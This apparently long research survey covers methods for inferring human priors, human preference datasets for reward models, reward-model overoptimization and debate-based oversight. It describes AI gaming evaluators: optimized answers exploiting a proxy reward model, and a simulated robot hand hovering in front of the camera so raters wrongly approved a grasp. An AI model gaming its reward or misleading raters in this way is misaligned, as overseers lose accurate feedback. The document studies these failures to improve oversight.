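A film's total takings can be predicted by multiplying its takings so far by about 1.5, so $40 million so far suggests a total of $60 million. The same rule would be absurd for life spans, since it would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112.

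The students' median guesses were indistinguishable from the best guesses for life spans, film takings, the lengths of films and poems, and the terms of American congressmen. The students took account of how common each total is, unlike the people in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, who ignored the proportions of engineers and lawyers.

Participants' guesses about pharaohs' reigns were too high. According to historical records, the best guess adds about 6.5 years to the time a pharaoh has already reigned. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a typical reign lasted, the median answer was 30 years, roughly twice the true figure. With a prior based on that answer, the best guess would add about 12 years, which closely matched the original guesses. The answers to two different questions thus pointed to the same mistaken belief, which is good evidence that both questions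 measured it accurately.

Nobody knew the true distribution of time spent on hold, so the researchers inferred the prior from people's guesses. A power law, with P(T) proportional to T^−γ for a total wait of T, fitted best. Under this prior, the best guess of the total wait for someone who has already waited t is 2^(1/γ) × t, or 1.33 × t at the fitted γ of 2.43. Someone who has waited 12 minutes would guess 16. If people had guessed 18 minutes instead, γ would have been about 1.7, and the log prior of a two-hour wait relative to a 12-minute one would have been 1.7 nats higher. A small error in the guesses can therefore cause a large error in the tail of the prior. The researchers also chose which shapes to try, much as a SHELF facilitator chooses a curve.

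Each student gave only one guess per subject, so these medians may describe the group without describing any individual student. In a 2008 reply with the same main title, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei showed that the medians also fit a much simpler account, in which each person remembers two cases, such as the ages at which two relatives died, and answers with the smaller of those that exceed t. If this account is right, the method recovers a prior that no individual labeller holds.

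### Answers that become the next question

In iterated learning, each answer becomes the data for the next question, which may go to the same person or someone else. It resembles the game of telephone, in which a whispered message drifts towards what the players expect to hear. Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that, under certain assumptions, the answers drift towards the learners' shared prior, whatever data the first question used.

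Suppose every learner starts out giving the wolf guidebook a probability of 90% and the snow guidebook 10%. They expect 50% of husky photographs to show snow if the wolf guidebook is right, and 95% if the snow guidebook is right. Each learner sees one photograph, updates their beliefs, and picks a guidebook with probability equal to their updated belief in it. They then pass on a new husky photograph, which shows snow with the probability given by that guidebook.

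If the chain starts with someone who has picked the snow guidebook, the photograph they pass on probably shows snow. A learner who sees snow still gives the wolf guidebook an 83% chance, and one who sees grass gives it 99%. The first learner after the starting person therefore picks the wolf guidebook about 83% of the time, the second 89.5%, and the third almost exactly 90%.

Once learners pick the wolf guidebook 90% of the time, the figure stays there, because guidebooks and photographs then occur together exactly as often as the learners' beliefs imply. A learner who sees only the photograph, and picks a guidebook in proportion to its probability given that photograph, leaves those frequencies unchanged. If a chain can get from any guidebook to any other, 90% is the only figure at which it can settle.

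The proof assumes that all the learners share one unchanging prior and apply Bayes' rule with a correct idea of how the data arise. It also assumes that they pick each guidebook in proportion to its probability. The Bayesian sampler similarly assumes that people answer from samples. Learners who always picked the likelier guidebook would choose the wolf guidebook after either photograph, so the chain would show it 100% of the time.

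In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009) ran each chain within a single person to test whether individuals, or only crowds, know these distributions. They asked 35 people in Australia and Louisiana for 20 linked predictions on each of eight subjects, with questions on different subjects mixed together. If someone predicted that a 39-year-old man would live to 80, their next life-span question was about a man whose age the computer had picked at random between 0 and 80.

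Within four questions, the answers no longer depended on where the chain had started. For the six topics they analysed further, the researchers compared the last ten answers in each chain with those of an ideal Bayesian who knew the real distributions, and found a close match (average R² of 0.93). But when compared directly with the real distributions, people's answers had the wrong spread for pharaohs and film takings, and the wrong shape for film lengths and baking times.

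Someone who remembered only two cases would soon give the same answer every time. In simulations, at least 94% of simulated people settled on one answer within ten questions on every subject except film takings, where 77% did. Real people kept adjusting their answers, and for film takings, 34 of the 35 tended to predict a higher total when they saw a higher figure. This is strong evidence that people weren't relying on two fixed memories, although that account fitted the pooled answers about poems and life spans slightly better than the Bayesian one. People might still remember many cases and recall a few new ones each time, but this would look the same as knowing the distribution, so developers wouldn't need to know which was happening.

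Lewandowsky and colleagues concede that nobody can identify the prior and the way people choose their answers separately, since both have to be inferred from the same answers. *The evolution of category systems within and between learners* argues that chains passing through different people should search a narrower set of hypotheses and end with simpler categories than chains within one person. A chain of labellers may therefore settle on a prior that is simpler than any individual labeller's.

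### Choices as steps of a sampling algorithm

Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms draw samples from a distribution by moving step by step among the possibilities. At each step, the algorithm proposes a move and accepts or rejects it. With a suitable acceptance rule, it visits each possibility in proportion to its probability. In *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, Sanborn and Griffiths had a person decide whether to accept each proposal.

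Participants first learned to tell farmed fish from ocean fish by height. In one condition, farmed fish averaged 3.66 cm with a standard deviation of 0.31 cm. Participants then saw two fish at a time and chose the one they thought came from the farm. The chosen fish stayed for the next round, and the computer paired it with a new one.

Suppose the current fish is 4.28 cm tall and the proposed one 3.97 cm. They are two standard deviations and one standard deviation above the average, so their probabilities are in the ratio of e^−2 to e^−0.5, or 0.135 to 0.607. Someone who chooses in proportion to belief accepts the new fish with probability

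0.607 / (0.607 + 0.135) = 0.82

If the two fish swapped roles, this person would accept the change only 18% of the time. Moves towards the shorter fish are therefore 4.5 times as likely as moves away from it. In the long run, the chain shows the shorter fish 4.5 times as often as the other, which matches how much more probable it is.

Sanborn and Griffiths dropped ten of their 50 participants, eight of them because their chains never met. On average, the remaining chains recovered the heights that people had learned, but with somewhat too much spread. As in Danz and colleagues' experiment, the researchers had supplied the belief themselves, so they could test how accurately the method recovered it, but only for beliefs formed minutes earlier.

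Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) studied beliefs that people already held about what animals look like. Eight people repeatedly chose which of two stick figures was the giraffe, and did the same for horses, cats and dogs. The figures had nine adjustable features, such as neck length. Less than 0.01% of the possible figures matched a person's idea of a given animal, so asking people to rate randomly chosen figures would have wasted nearly all their time.

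As a check, 80 new people compared the chains' average figure for each animal with the average from an ordinary sorting task. The chains' average got 99% of the votes for the giraffe but only 25% for the cat. In another experiment, on fruit, the chains had not converged even after 2,001 choices per person for each fruit.

The method also leaves the size of differences in log probability uncertain. Many people choose more decisively than their beliefs warrant, as if they had first raised each probability to some power γ. The chain then samples from the distribution raised to that power, which keeps the figures in the same order of probability but multiplies every gap in log probability by γ. If γ is 2, a labeller who puts the wolf guidebook 9 nats ahead looks like one who puts it 18 nats ahead, and the error can't be detected from the chain.

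Assuming coherent beliefs is even riskier when the options are descriptions. In the Linda experiment, 85% of students judged "feminist bank teller" more probable than "bank teller". If labellers chose the same way, a chain would show feminist bank tellers almost six times as often as bank tellers. No coherent prior allows this, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The chain would still converge, so convergence is not evidence that people hold a coherent prior.

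### One feature at a time

A choice between two options yields at most one bit of information. In *Gibbs Sampling with People*, Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) gave participants a slider instead. To find the colour of lavender, one person adjusts the hue, the next adjusts the saturation of the resulting colour, and a third adjusts its lightness. The cycle then repeats. This procedure corresponds to Gibbs sampling, an algorithm that redraws one feature at a time while holding the others fixed.

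The project consisted of 25 experiments with 5,178 participants. In the first, 322 new people rated how well colours produced with sliders or through two-way choices matched words such as "lavender" and "eggshell". The slider colours got clearly better ratings, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time that sliders take. In another experiment, 293 Americans adjusted ten features of computer-generated faces to make them look, for example, trustworthy or youthful. One pass through the ten features was enough to produce highly rated faces.

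Such ratings show that the samples are good examples of the word, but not that they have the right spread, which a prior also needs. Ratings improved further when the researchers averaged ten people's slider settings at each step, but averaging makes the procedure less like sampling and more like a search for a single best answer.

The spread of the answers is also ambiguous. Harrison and colleagues point out that it can come from noise within each person or from differences between people. In these data, a hundred people who are each sure of a different shade look the same as a hundred people who are all unsure.

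They also found that the image generator's biases may have contributed to the prevalence of white faces. They warn researchers not to use the method to produce machine learning training data without making clear that they are studying stereotypes, not facts. Imitative generalization would train models on human judgments, including stereotypes, and would rely on D to correct false judgments.

Kumar, Correa and colleagues (2022) used the method to make tasks for machine learning in *Using Natural Language and Program Abstractions to Instill Human Inductive Biases in Machines*. Participants saw a board of 16 red and blue squares with one square covered, and chose the colour for it that would let a very simple rule describe the board. The next person got the completed board with another square covered, so each new board took 16 judgments. Ellis reports that the networks in this project came closer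 to human priors when the researchers also trained them on language or programs. Others have since run the same sampling methods on GPT-4 (*Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, 2024).

### A prior over written rules

Priors about colours and fish are very different from priors about guidebooks. The prior that Ellis fitted to human judgments is much closer, because it covers rules written in English. In the smaller of its two tests, eight people saw a few numbers from a hidden set and rated how likely other numbers were to belong to it.

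Suppose people see 2, 8, 16 and 64. The rule might be "powers of two", which covers seven numbers up to 100, or "2, 8, 16 or 64", which covers four. If the examples are random members of the set, they are (7/4)⁴, or about 9.4, times as probable under the second rule, which favors it by 2.2 nats. But people are almost certain that the other powers of two belong. If they gave 32 a 95% chance of belonging, and considered only these two rules, their prior must have favored "powers of two" by ln 19 + 2.2, or about 5.2, nats.

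The second rule is a small example of a Z that merely copies out the answers in D, and the ratings show how heavily people penalize it. Unlike pairwise comparisons, the ratings also give a scale for the prior, because people are weighing the prior against evidence of known strength.

Developers could try this with the husky guidebooks by showing a labeller imaginary photographs that each favour the snow guidebook by 2.9 nats, and counting how many it takes before the labeller switches guidebooks. Someone who switches at the fourth photograph initially favoured the wolf guidebook by 8.8 to 11.8 nats. The estimate would be wrong if people misjudged the evidence. For example, if they responded to each photograph half as strongly as they should, a true gap of 9.2 nats would look like 18 to 21 nats.

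Ellis calculated each rule's log prior as a weighted sum of 384 numbers that represent the rule's meaning. A ready-made network produced the numbers, and Ellis fitted one set of weights for all rules to people's answers. The whole system had about 400 adjustable parameters, and training took at most an hour or so on a laptop.

For comparison, Ellis tried using a language model's probability for each sentence as the prior. This worked fairly well for numbers but badly for the coloured shapes, where the result depended heavily on how a rule was phrased. The fitted prior could depend on the rule's meaning instead. Writing the rules in Python made the match with people's answers about numbers much worse, even with a fitted prior, which is some evidence for writing Z in plain English.

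Ellis also tested the fitted prior on two rules that were not in the original data. The first picked out shapes of the most common colour, and the second those of the least common. Sixteen new participants, mostly from Ellis's own department, tried to learn them. The system correctly predicted that people would learn the first rule after two batches of examples. It predicted four batches for the second, but people needed three. A scheme that trains an imitation model on some guidebooks and applies it to others needs this sort of transfer, though two easy rules are a very small test.

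Some of the apparent human prior may come from how the candidate rules were generated. The system could only rank rules that a language model had proposed, and for the shapes, Ellis's prompt asked the model to make them "as simple and general as you can", so a preference for simplicity was present before the fitted prior had any effect. Ellis also notes that people's answers probably reflect memory and order effects that the system doesn't capture well, and the fitted prior may include some of these effects.

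### What it costs to infer a prior

The experiments needed very different numbers of judgments. The count for Ellis's shapes assumes that about 20 people judged each concept and gave 45 answers each, and it includes the answers that Ellis held back for testing.

| Experiment | What one prior covers | Judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and Tenenbaum, single guesses | One quantity | 126 to 197 |
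| Lewandowsky and colleagues, linked guesses | One quantity | 700 |
| Harrison and colleagues, colours | Three features, for one word | 150 |
| Harrison and colleagues, faces | Ten features, for one adjective | 750 |
| Sanborn and colleagues, animals | Nine features, for one animal and one person | 999 |
| Ellis, shapes | Short rules about coloured shapes | About 100,000 |

Sanborn and colleagues paid $10 an hour, and 999 choices took an hour to an hour and a half, so inferring one person's idea of a giraffe cost $10 to $15. A pooled answer from an expert panel would cost about $590 at the rates assumed earlier. For everyday quantities, developers could easily afford to infer a separate prior for each of many labellers instead of pooling their priors.

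These experiments would take much longer with long texts. Suppose a guidebook has 1,000 claims of 15 words each, and people redraw one claim at a time after reading all the others. Each reading takes about an hour, so a single pass takes about 1,000 hours, and a chain may need many passes. Developers could save most of this time if they knew which claims were independent, but they would have to learn that from people too.

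Developers also learn little from chains about hypotheses that people find very implausible. If labellers consider the snow guidebook 10,000 times less plausible than the wolf guidebook, a chain that moves between the two will show the snow guidebook about once in 10,000 steps. After 1,000 steps, developers would probably never have seen it, so they couldn't tell whether the gap was 9 nats (a factor of about 10,000) or 90.

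Weighing the prior against evidence works better here, because developers can make the evidence strong enough to offset the prior. They could use this method on a few hundred pairs of short rules to measure how many nats a given difference in the imitation model's scores corresponds to, then rescale the remaining scores. This assumes the same rescaling holds for long guidebooks, where labellers may no longer be able to tell which guidebook a photograph supports.

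## Human judgments collected to train AI systems

AI companies already collect human comparisons in bulk and train networks on them by the method Barnes had in mind for her guidebooks. These comparisons are cheap and quick to collect. But people often contradict each other and themselves, and they usually judge which chatbot answer they like rather than how plausible a guidebook is.

### From choices to scores

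A reward model is a network that gives each answer a score, r. Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the chance that someone chooses answer A over answer B:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If an untrained network gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5, the formula gives A a 43% chance of winning. When a labeller chooses A, training raises A's score and lowers B's, each in proportion to the 0.57 probability the formula gave B. With a step size of 1, the scores become 0.77 and −0.07, and A's chance rises to 70%. If 80 labellers in 100 choose A, A's score settles ln(80/20), or 1.4 nats, above B's.

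All of a real network's scores depend on the same weights, so training on each choice also shifts the scores of answers that nobody has compared. Developers rely on this when they train a chatbot to write answers with high scores, and imitative generalization would rely on it in its search for a background model.

### How many comparisons exist

Anthropic's HH dataset, from 2022, is one of the early large collections of human judgments. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 169,352 comparisons in it, made by only 115 people. Also in 2022, researchers at Stanford inferred 385,000 preferences from Reddit scores, without asking anyone for a judgment. They looked for pairs of comments in which the later one had the higher score, and counted it as the preferred one (*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*,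 2026).

Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Community Alignment, has more comparisons than HH, from far more people. Paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the best of four answers, usually several times in one conversation. The French government's compar:IA collects votes from unpaid visitors who see two anonymous answers side by side (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). The largest documented collection belongs to Arena, a company whose website works in a similar way. Arena, then called LMArena, reported more than 3 million votes around its second anniversary. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, later gave a total of more than 82 million, though the two totals may not count the same things.

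| Collection | Judgments | People |
|---|---|---|
| HH (2022) | 169,352 | 115 paid workers |
| Stanford Human Preferences (2022) | 385,000 | Reddit users |
| PRISM (2024) | 27,172 | 1,500 paid participants |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 233,319 | 3,603 paid annotators |
| compar:IA (to February 2026) | Over 250,000 | Unpaid visitors |
| Arena (to mid-2026) | Over 82 million | Unpaid visitors |

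The biggest AI companies probably have large private collections too. *Users as Annotators* (2025) reports that they employ full-time teams to compare answers.

Few projects publish a price per judgment. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) paid 87 participants $14 an hour for about half an hour each and collected 821 usable judgments, or about 74 cents a judgment. That estimate probably includes time spent on other parts of the task, and it includes pay for answers the researchers threw out. An expert's answer would cost about $50 at the rates assumed earlier. An expert who answered 20 questions a day would need 53 years to produce as many judgments as Community Alignment and nearly 19,000 years to produce as many as Arena.

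### Agreement with others and with oneself

Two people comparing the same pair of chatbot answers usually agree about three times in four. Agreement was 78% in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), where annotators judged how AI agents handled private information, and nearly 80% in *TaP* (2025).

Raw agreement can be misleading. The PrivacyAlign annotators also marked answers that left out something important, and agreed 76% of the time. But they marked only 16.5% of answers, so two people marking that share at random would have agreed 72% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.12 for omissions and 0.61 for preferences.

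Labellers can agree much more on narrow questions. For *IndoPref* (2025), two groups of Indonesian speakers were given clear instructions with examples and rated answers for relevance and fluency. Their agreement on a similar scale was 0.97 and 0.86. Developers might get similar agreement by asking labellers whether a guidebook contradicts itself, but the answers would tell them little about whether huskies look like wolves.

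People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later and chose the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% for answers they had first called "much better" and 59% for "slightly better". If every choice has the same independent chance of error, a repeat rate of 68% means that people pick the answer they like less 20% of the time. A network trained on such choices would learn a gap of 1.4 nats between the two answers. The gap would be 1.7 nats for the "much better" pairs and 0.9 for the "slightly better" ones, so the network would learn rather similar gaps for strong and weak preferences. The sample is very small, but it suggests that developers should ask people how strong their preferences are instead of inferring it from how often they make the same choice.

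Annotators' standards can change over longer periods. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), an annotator rated some of the same images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.54. The researchers thought the changes came at least partly from the annotator becoming more critical, not just from carelessness. A year-long search would face this problem even with the same labellers throughout.

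Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, ask whether some of these answers reflect any preference at all. They compared pairs of scores that the same person had given to nearly identical content, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more on a 100-point scale. They found that 20% of such pairs were inconsistent in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset about harmful requests. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

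Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 inconsistencies involving identical content. They attributed 25 to people having no real opinion and 14 to people making one up on the spot from whatever they happened to notice. Labellers would probably do both when rating guidebooks. Someone who has never thought about how breeds get their names may well give a rating just because the task requires one. An "I don't know" button would help, since surveys that add this option get very different answers.

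### Random error and shared leanings

If labellers err independently 20% of the time, the majority of nine will be right 98% of the time. Developers can therefore remove most random error by collecting nine judgments per pair, which costs about $6.70 at 74 cents a judgment. They can also let the network average over many similar pairs.

Majority voting strengthens a bias that labellers share, such as a preference for length. If each labeller has a 60% chance of picking the longer of two equally plausible guidebooks, the majority of nine will pick it 73% of the time, and the majority of a thousand almost every time.

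Inconsistent answers can also skew the data in one direction. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. Random answering may explain some of this, because random ratings average about 50 points and so lower the average for requests that deserve 90, but the data are skewed either way. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers couldn't avoid the problem by screening applicants on those traits.

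In human choices, flattery is a smaller problem than many researchers have supposed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to measure how much answers agreed with the user in three datasets of human choices. When one of two answers was more agreeable, people chose it 59% of the time in HH and in Arena votes, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. A reward model that learned only this preference would score the agreeable answer higher by about 0.36 nats for HH and Arena and 0.1 for Community Alignment.

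Much of that agreement was deserved, because the user was right. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena's voters still chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators favored the less agreeable answer by 2 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena's voters pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators may have been thinking more about values. The collections also differ in their users and questions, so the task may not explain all of the gap.

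Ratings used to elicit a prior should partly reflect whether the labeller agrees. A guidebook should get a high rating for matching what people already believe about dogs, but not for complimenting dog lovers on their insight. An agreeableness score can't separate these effects, so developers would have to vary the compliments while holding the claims fixed. They could test length and confident wording in the same way. Confident wording is a particular worry because people often judge experts whose claims they can't check by tone and crispness, as *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out.

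### Who answers, and what they can choose

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgments come from very few people, sometimes employees of the developer. It describes one pool that was 89% male with a median age of 26.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from five countries, to see how much background matters. For each question, people chose among four answers from language models, three of which the researchers had picked to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. People's preferences varied widely within every country. The answers that 21 language models gave in English varied much less, and covered only 41% of people's preferences.

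The narrow range of answers limits what labellers can express. When a model wrote four answers in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included one that favoured traditional values, so labellers who held those values usually had no answer that reflected them. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues also tried four ways of steering a chatbot towards particular values, with an AI judge choosing the preferred answers. These methods had little effect with the ordinary answers but worked much better with the diverse ones. Labellers could face the same limit with guidebooks. If a language model proposes ten explanations of the word "husky" and all of them concern appearance, a labeller who thinks the name refers to a dog's job can't express that view by choosing one. This is a good reason to let people write some of the background models themselves.

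Some participants may be submitting AI-generated answers instead of their own. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasted text while 250 people answered a survey about drones and privacy. They suspected AI use by fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with researchers, but by more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. When they asked Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no suspected cases. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but also made the answers worse. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers reported seeing AI-generated answers. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) found more AI-generated answers in surveys from after 2022 than in earlier ones.

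These studies looked at written answers. Nobody seems to have measured how many people use AI to choose between two texts. Such use would be harder to detect because a click leaves no wording to examine. The AI annotators in *TaP* agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people, so high agreement among labellers would not be reassuring, and a sudden rise would be reason to suspect that many of them had started asking the same chatbot.

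### Searching against a learned judge

A hard search for high-scoring answers also finds answers that the reward model overrates. To measure how much harm this does, researchers need a "true" score to compare with the learned one. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human judges to provide that score. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the first model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against the proxy and scored them with the first model. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the true score first rose with the square root of the optimization pressure, K, and then fell.

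K measures, in nats, how far the optimized answers have moved from what the chatbot would normally write. Picking the best of N answers gives a K of about ln N − 1. The table uses invented numbers to show a curve of this shape. The proxy's score follows √K, and the true score follows √K − K/6.

| K | Roughly the best of | Proxy's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 answers | 1.0 | 0.8 |
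| 4 | 150 answers | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 22,000 answers | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 24 million answers | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 36 | 10¹⁶ answers | 6.0 | 0.0 |

In the last row, the true gain has disappeared, but developers who saw only the proxy's score would believe the answers were still improving. Nobody can produce 10¹⁶ answers, but training a model to maximize the score can apply similar optimization pressure without producing that many.

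More data helps little. Aouad and colleagues proved a limit for a simplified case in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. Developers can therefore do no better than find the best of those 2M, which is about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above average. That comes to 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons, 5.2 for 300,000 and 6.2 for Arena's 82 million.

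Their experiments followed the same pattern. They used a large reward model as the true judge, trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its choices, and used these to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. The highest true score they could reach grew almost exactly in line with √(log M), although log M fitted nearly as well. The pattern held when they added random noise that reversed about a third of the choices, which supports the view that random error isn't the main obstacle.

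The usual remedy is to stop early. Under Aouad and colleagues' theory, K should be at most about ln M, which is 12.6 nats for 300,000 comparisons. This is a severe restriction for a background model. Settling a claim that is equally likely to be true or false takes ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so 12.6 nats would settle about 18 claims, while a guidebook might contain a thousand.

Collecting new ratings during the search may loosen this limit. The theory assumes that people make all their comparisons before the search begins, whereas Barnes has them keep rating whatever the search reaches. If each new batch of 600 comparisons raised the limit by another ln 600, or 6.4 nats, a search could settle 1,000 claims in about 110 batches, using some 65,000 comparisons. Nobody has shown that the limit rises in this way, and Aouad and colleagues leave such adaptive collection to future work. If it does, many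 small batches would need far fewer comparisons than one huge collection.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that this reduces exploitation without eliminating it. It should work best against errors specific to one network, but if labellers favour confident prose, every network trained on their choices will reward it too.

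These curves measure how badly a proxy copies its judge. They don't include any error by the judge, because the true judge in the experiments was a network and was right by definition. With human judges, developers would have to add the difference between what people choose and what they believe.

### Preference and plausibility

These collections record which answers people prefer. HH's workers picked the more helpful answer while imagining that they had written the request, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked people which answer they would prefer to receive. No fact could prove someone wrong for preferring an answer because it is kind, short or nicely laid out, whereas a labeller who finds the snow guidebook more plausible is making a claim about the world. The existing collections therefore can't supply a prior over background models, although developers could use the same websites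 and workers to collect one.

If developers asked about plausibility instead, labellers could interpret the word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" means informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so asking them again doesn't reveal the difference. "Plausible" could likewise mean probable, or well told, as it may have for the people who judged Linda. Developers would need to interview some labellers about how they understood the question.

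Quality control in these projects mostly checks whether annotators are paying attention. Community Alignment trained its annotators, tested their attention and audited their explanations, which is more than many projects do. But nobody asked annotators for probabilities or scored them against actual events, as forecasting tournaments do. AISI's agenda lists as open questions whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to confident or well-calibrated raters, pooled their judgments, let them discuss the question first or gave them more time. Expert panels and forecasting tournaments have tried all of these, so developers have methods to copy, but they don't yet know whether the benefits carry over to reward models.

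### Interpreting feedback through the rater's beliefs

People sometimes give sincere, sensible ratings that rest on a mistake about what they are looking at. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, and some people approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the approval as a judgment of what the person believed had happened.

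The developers describe behaviour by its features and assume that a rating is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the rater believes the feature is present. Suppose someone gives 5 points to a video in which they see a grasp and a smooth movement, and 4 points to one in which they see only a grasp. A grasp is then worth 4 points to them and smoothness is worth 1. If the first video really showed a smooth movement without a grasp, the developers should score it 1 instead of 5.

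This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. If a rater saw a grasp and a smooth movement in every video and gave each video 5 points, developers couldn't tell whether the rater valued the grasp, the smooth movement or both. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features people believe they see cover all the combinations that can occur. They also show that developers don't need an exact model of the rater's beliefs, as long as their model is rich enough to represent the true one. Lang and Forré suggest building it from a large AI model but haven't tested this.

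Lang and Forré take people's beliefs as known and try to learn their values. Imitative generalization would have to reverse this method, because it needs to learn the beliefs. The method could still help with misreadings. If a labeller calls the snow guidebook plausible because they thought it said that huskies live in snowy places, developers should apply the rating to that claim and leave the actual rule unrated. They could detect such misreadings by asking some labellers to restate each guidebook in their own words before rating it. A misunderstanding is easier to spot than an unreasonable prior, because developers can check the restatement against the guidebook's text.

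### Whether more judgments would help

For texts that people can read, the main obstacle is the quality of the judgments. The money spent on Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons could pay for nine judgments on each of about 26,000 pairs of short guidebooks. That would remove most random error, but it would not remove any preference raters have for long or confident writing, or any tendency to confuse how well a guidebook is written with how probable it is.

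Comparing longer texts would cost more. Reading two guidebooks of 15,000 words each takes about two hours, so comparing 233,319 such pairs would take 265 people a year of full-time work and, at Community Alignment's rates, cost between $13 million and $42 million. A large AI company could pay this, but it would be unwise to do so before a much smaller study had shown that people give the same answer a week later, and that their answers don't change when someone rewrites the losing guidebook in a more confident tone.

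If Z grows to the trillions of words Christiano once imagined, a person could not make even one comparison, because reading the first text would take longer than a lifetime.

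## AI assistance for people judging large bodies of claims

If Z is as large as a library or a network's weights, nobody can read it. AI assistants or debaters would have to find the few claims that its plausibility depends on and ask a person about those. This plan assumes that answers to small questions can determine how probable a huge body of claims is, which isn't true in general.

### Small questions about a large text

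Debate is the best-developed way to narrow a large question to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that writes a large change to a program while another AI reviews it for flaws. The reviewer objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes a single step, and they end up disagreeing about which version of a software library the company uses. A person can look that up without understanding the program.

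Rohin Shah suggested doing something similar for the prior in a discussion published with Geoffrey Irving's notes in *Learning the smooth prior*. Suppose one debater gives Z a probability of 10⁻³⁰, by multiplying 10⁻¹³ for the first half by 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half if the first is true. The opponent accepts the first figure but puts the second at 10⁻¹¹, which gives Z a probability of 10⁻²⁴. They split the second half again and continue until they disagree about one sentence. A Z of a trillion words contains about 67 billion claims of 15 words each, so 36 halvings would reach a single claim.

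The person then judges how probable that sentence is if everything else in Z is true. This is easy for "a husky is a type of dog", because hardly anything else in Z could change the answer. But a claim about how much huskies eat might depend on what Z contains about their weight, their work and the Arctic climate. The person can look at only a few of those passages, so the procedure works only if a few are enough. Shah thought this was no harder than any other debate in which the debaters can quote from a large document. Irving replied that neither of them knew what such a debate would look like or whether a person could check it.

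### What small groups of claims leave open

Take three claims, A, B and C. Each has a probability of 1/2, and any two of them have a probability of 1/4 of both being true. The table shows three ways this can happen, two of them using one roll of a four-sided die.

| What the claims are about | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|
| A: the die shows 1 or 2. B: it shows 1 or 3. C: it shows 2 or 3. | 0 |
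| A, B and C: three separate coins each land heads. | 1/8 |
| A: the die shows 1 or 2. B: it shows 1 or 3. C: it shows 1 or 4. | 1/4 |

In the top row, any two claims have one number in common, but no number makes all three true. In the bottom row, a 1 makes all three true. Someone who judged every claim and every pair perfectly would give the same answers in all three cases, so those answers can't determine the probability that all three claims are true. By mixing the cases, we can give that probability any value from 0 to 1/4.

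Larger groups have the same problem. Suppose an even number of ten claims (possibly zero) are false, and every combination that fits is equally likely. Any nine of the claims then have a 1 in 512 chance of all being true, and so do all ten. If an odd number are false instead, any nine still have a 1 in 512 chance, but the ten can't all be true.

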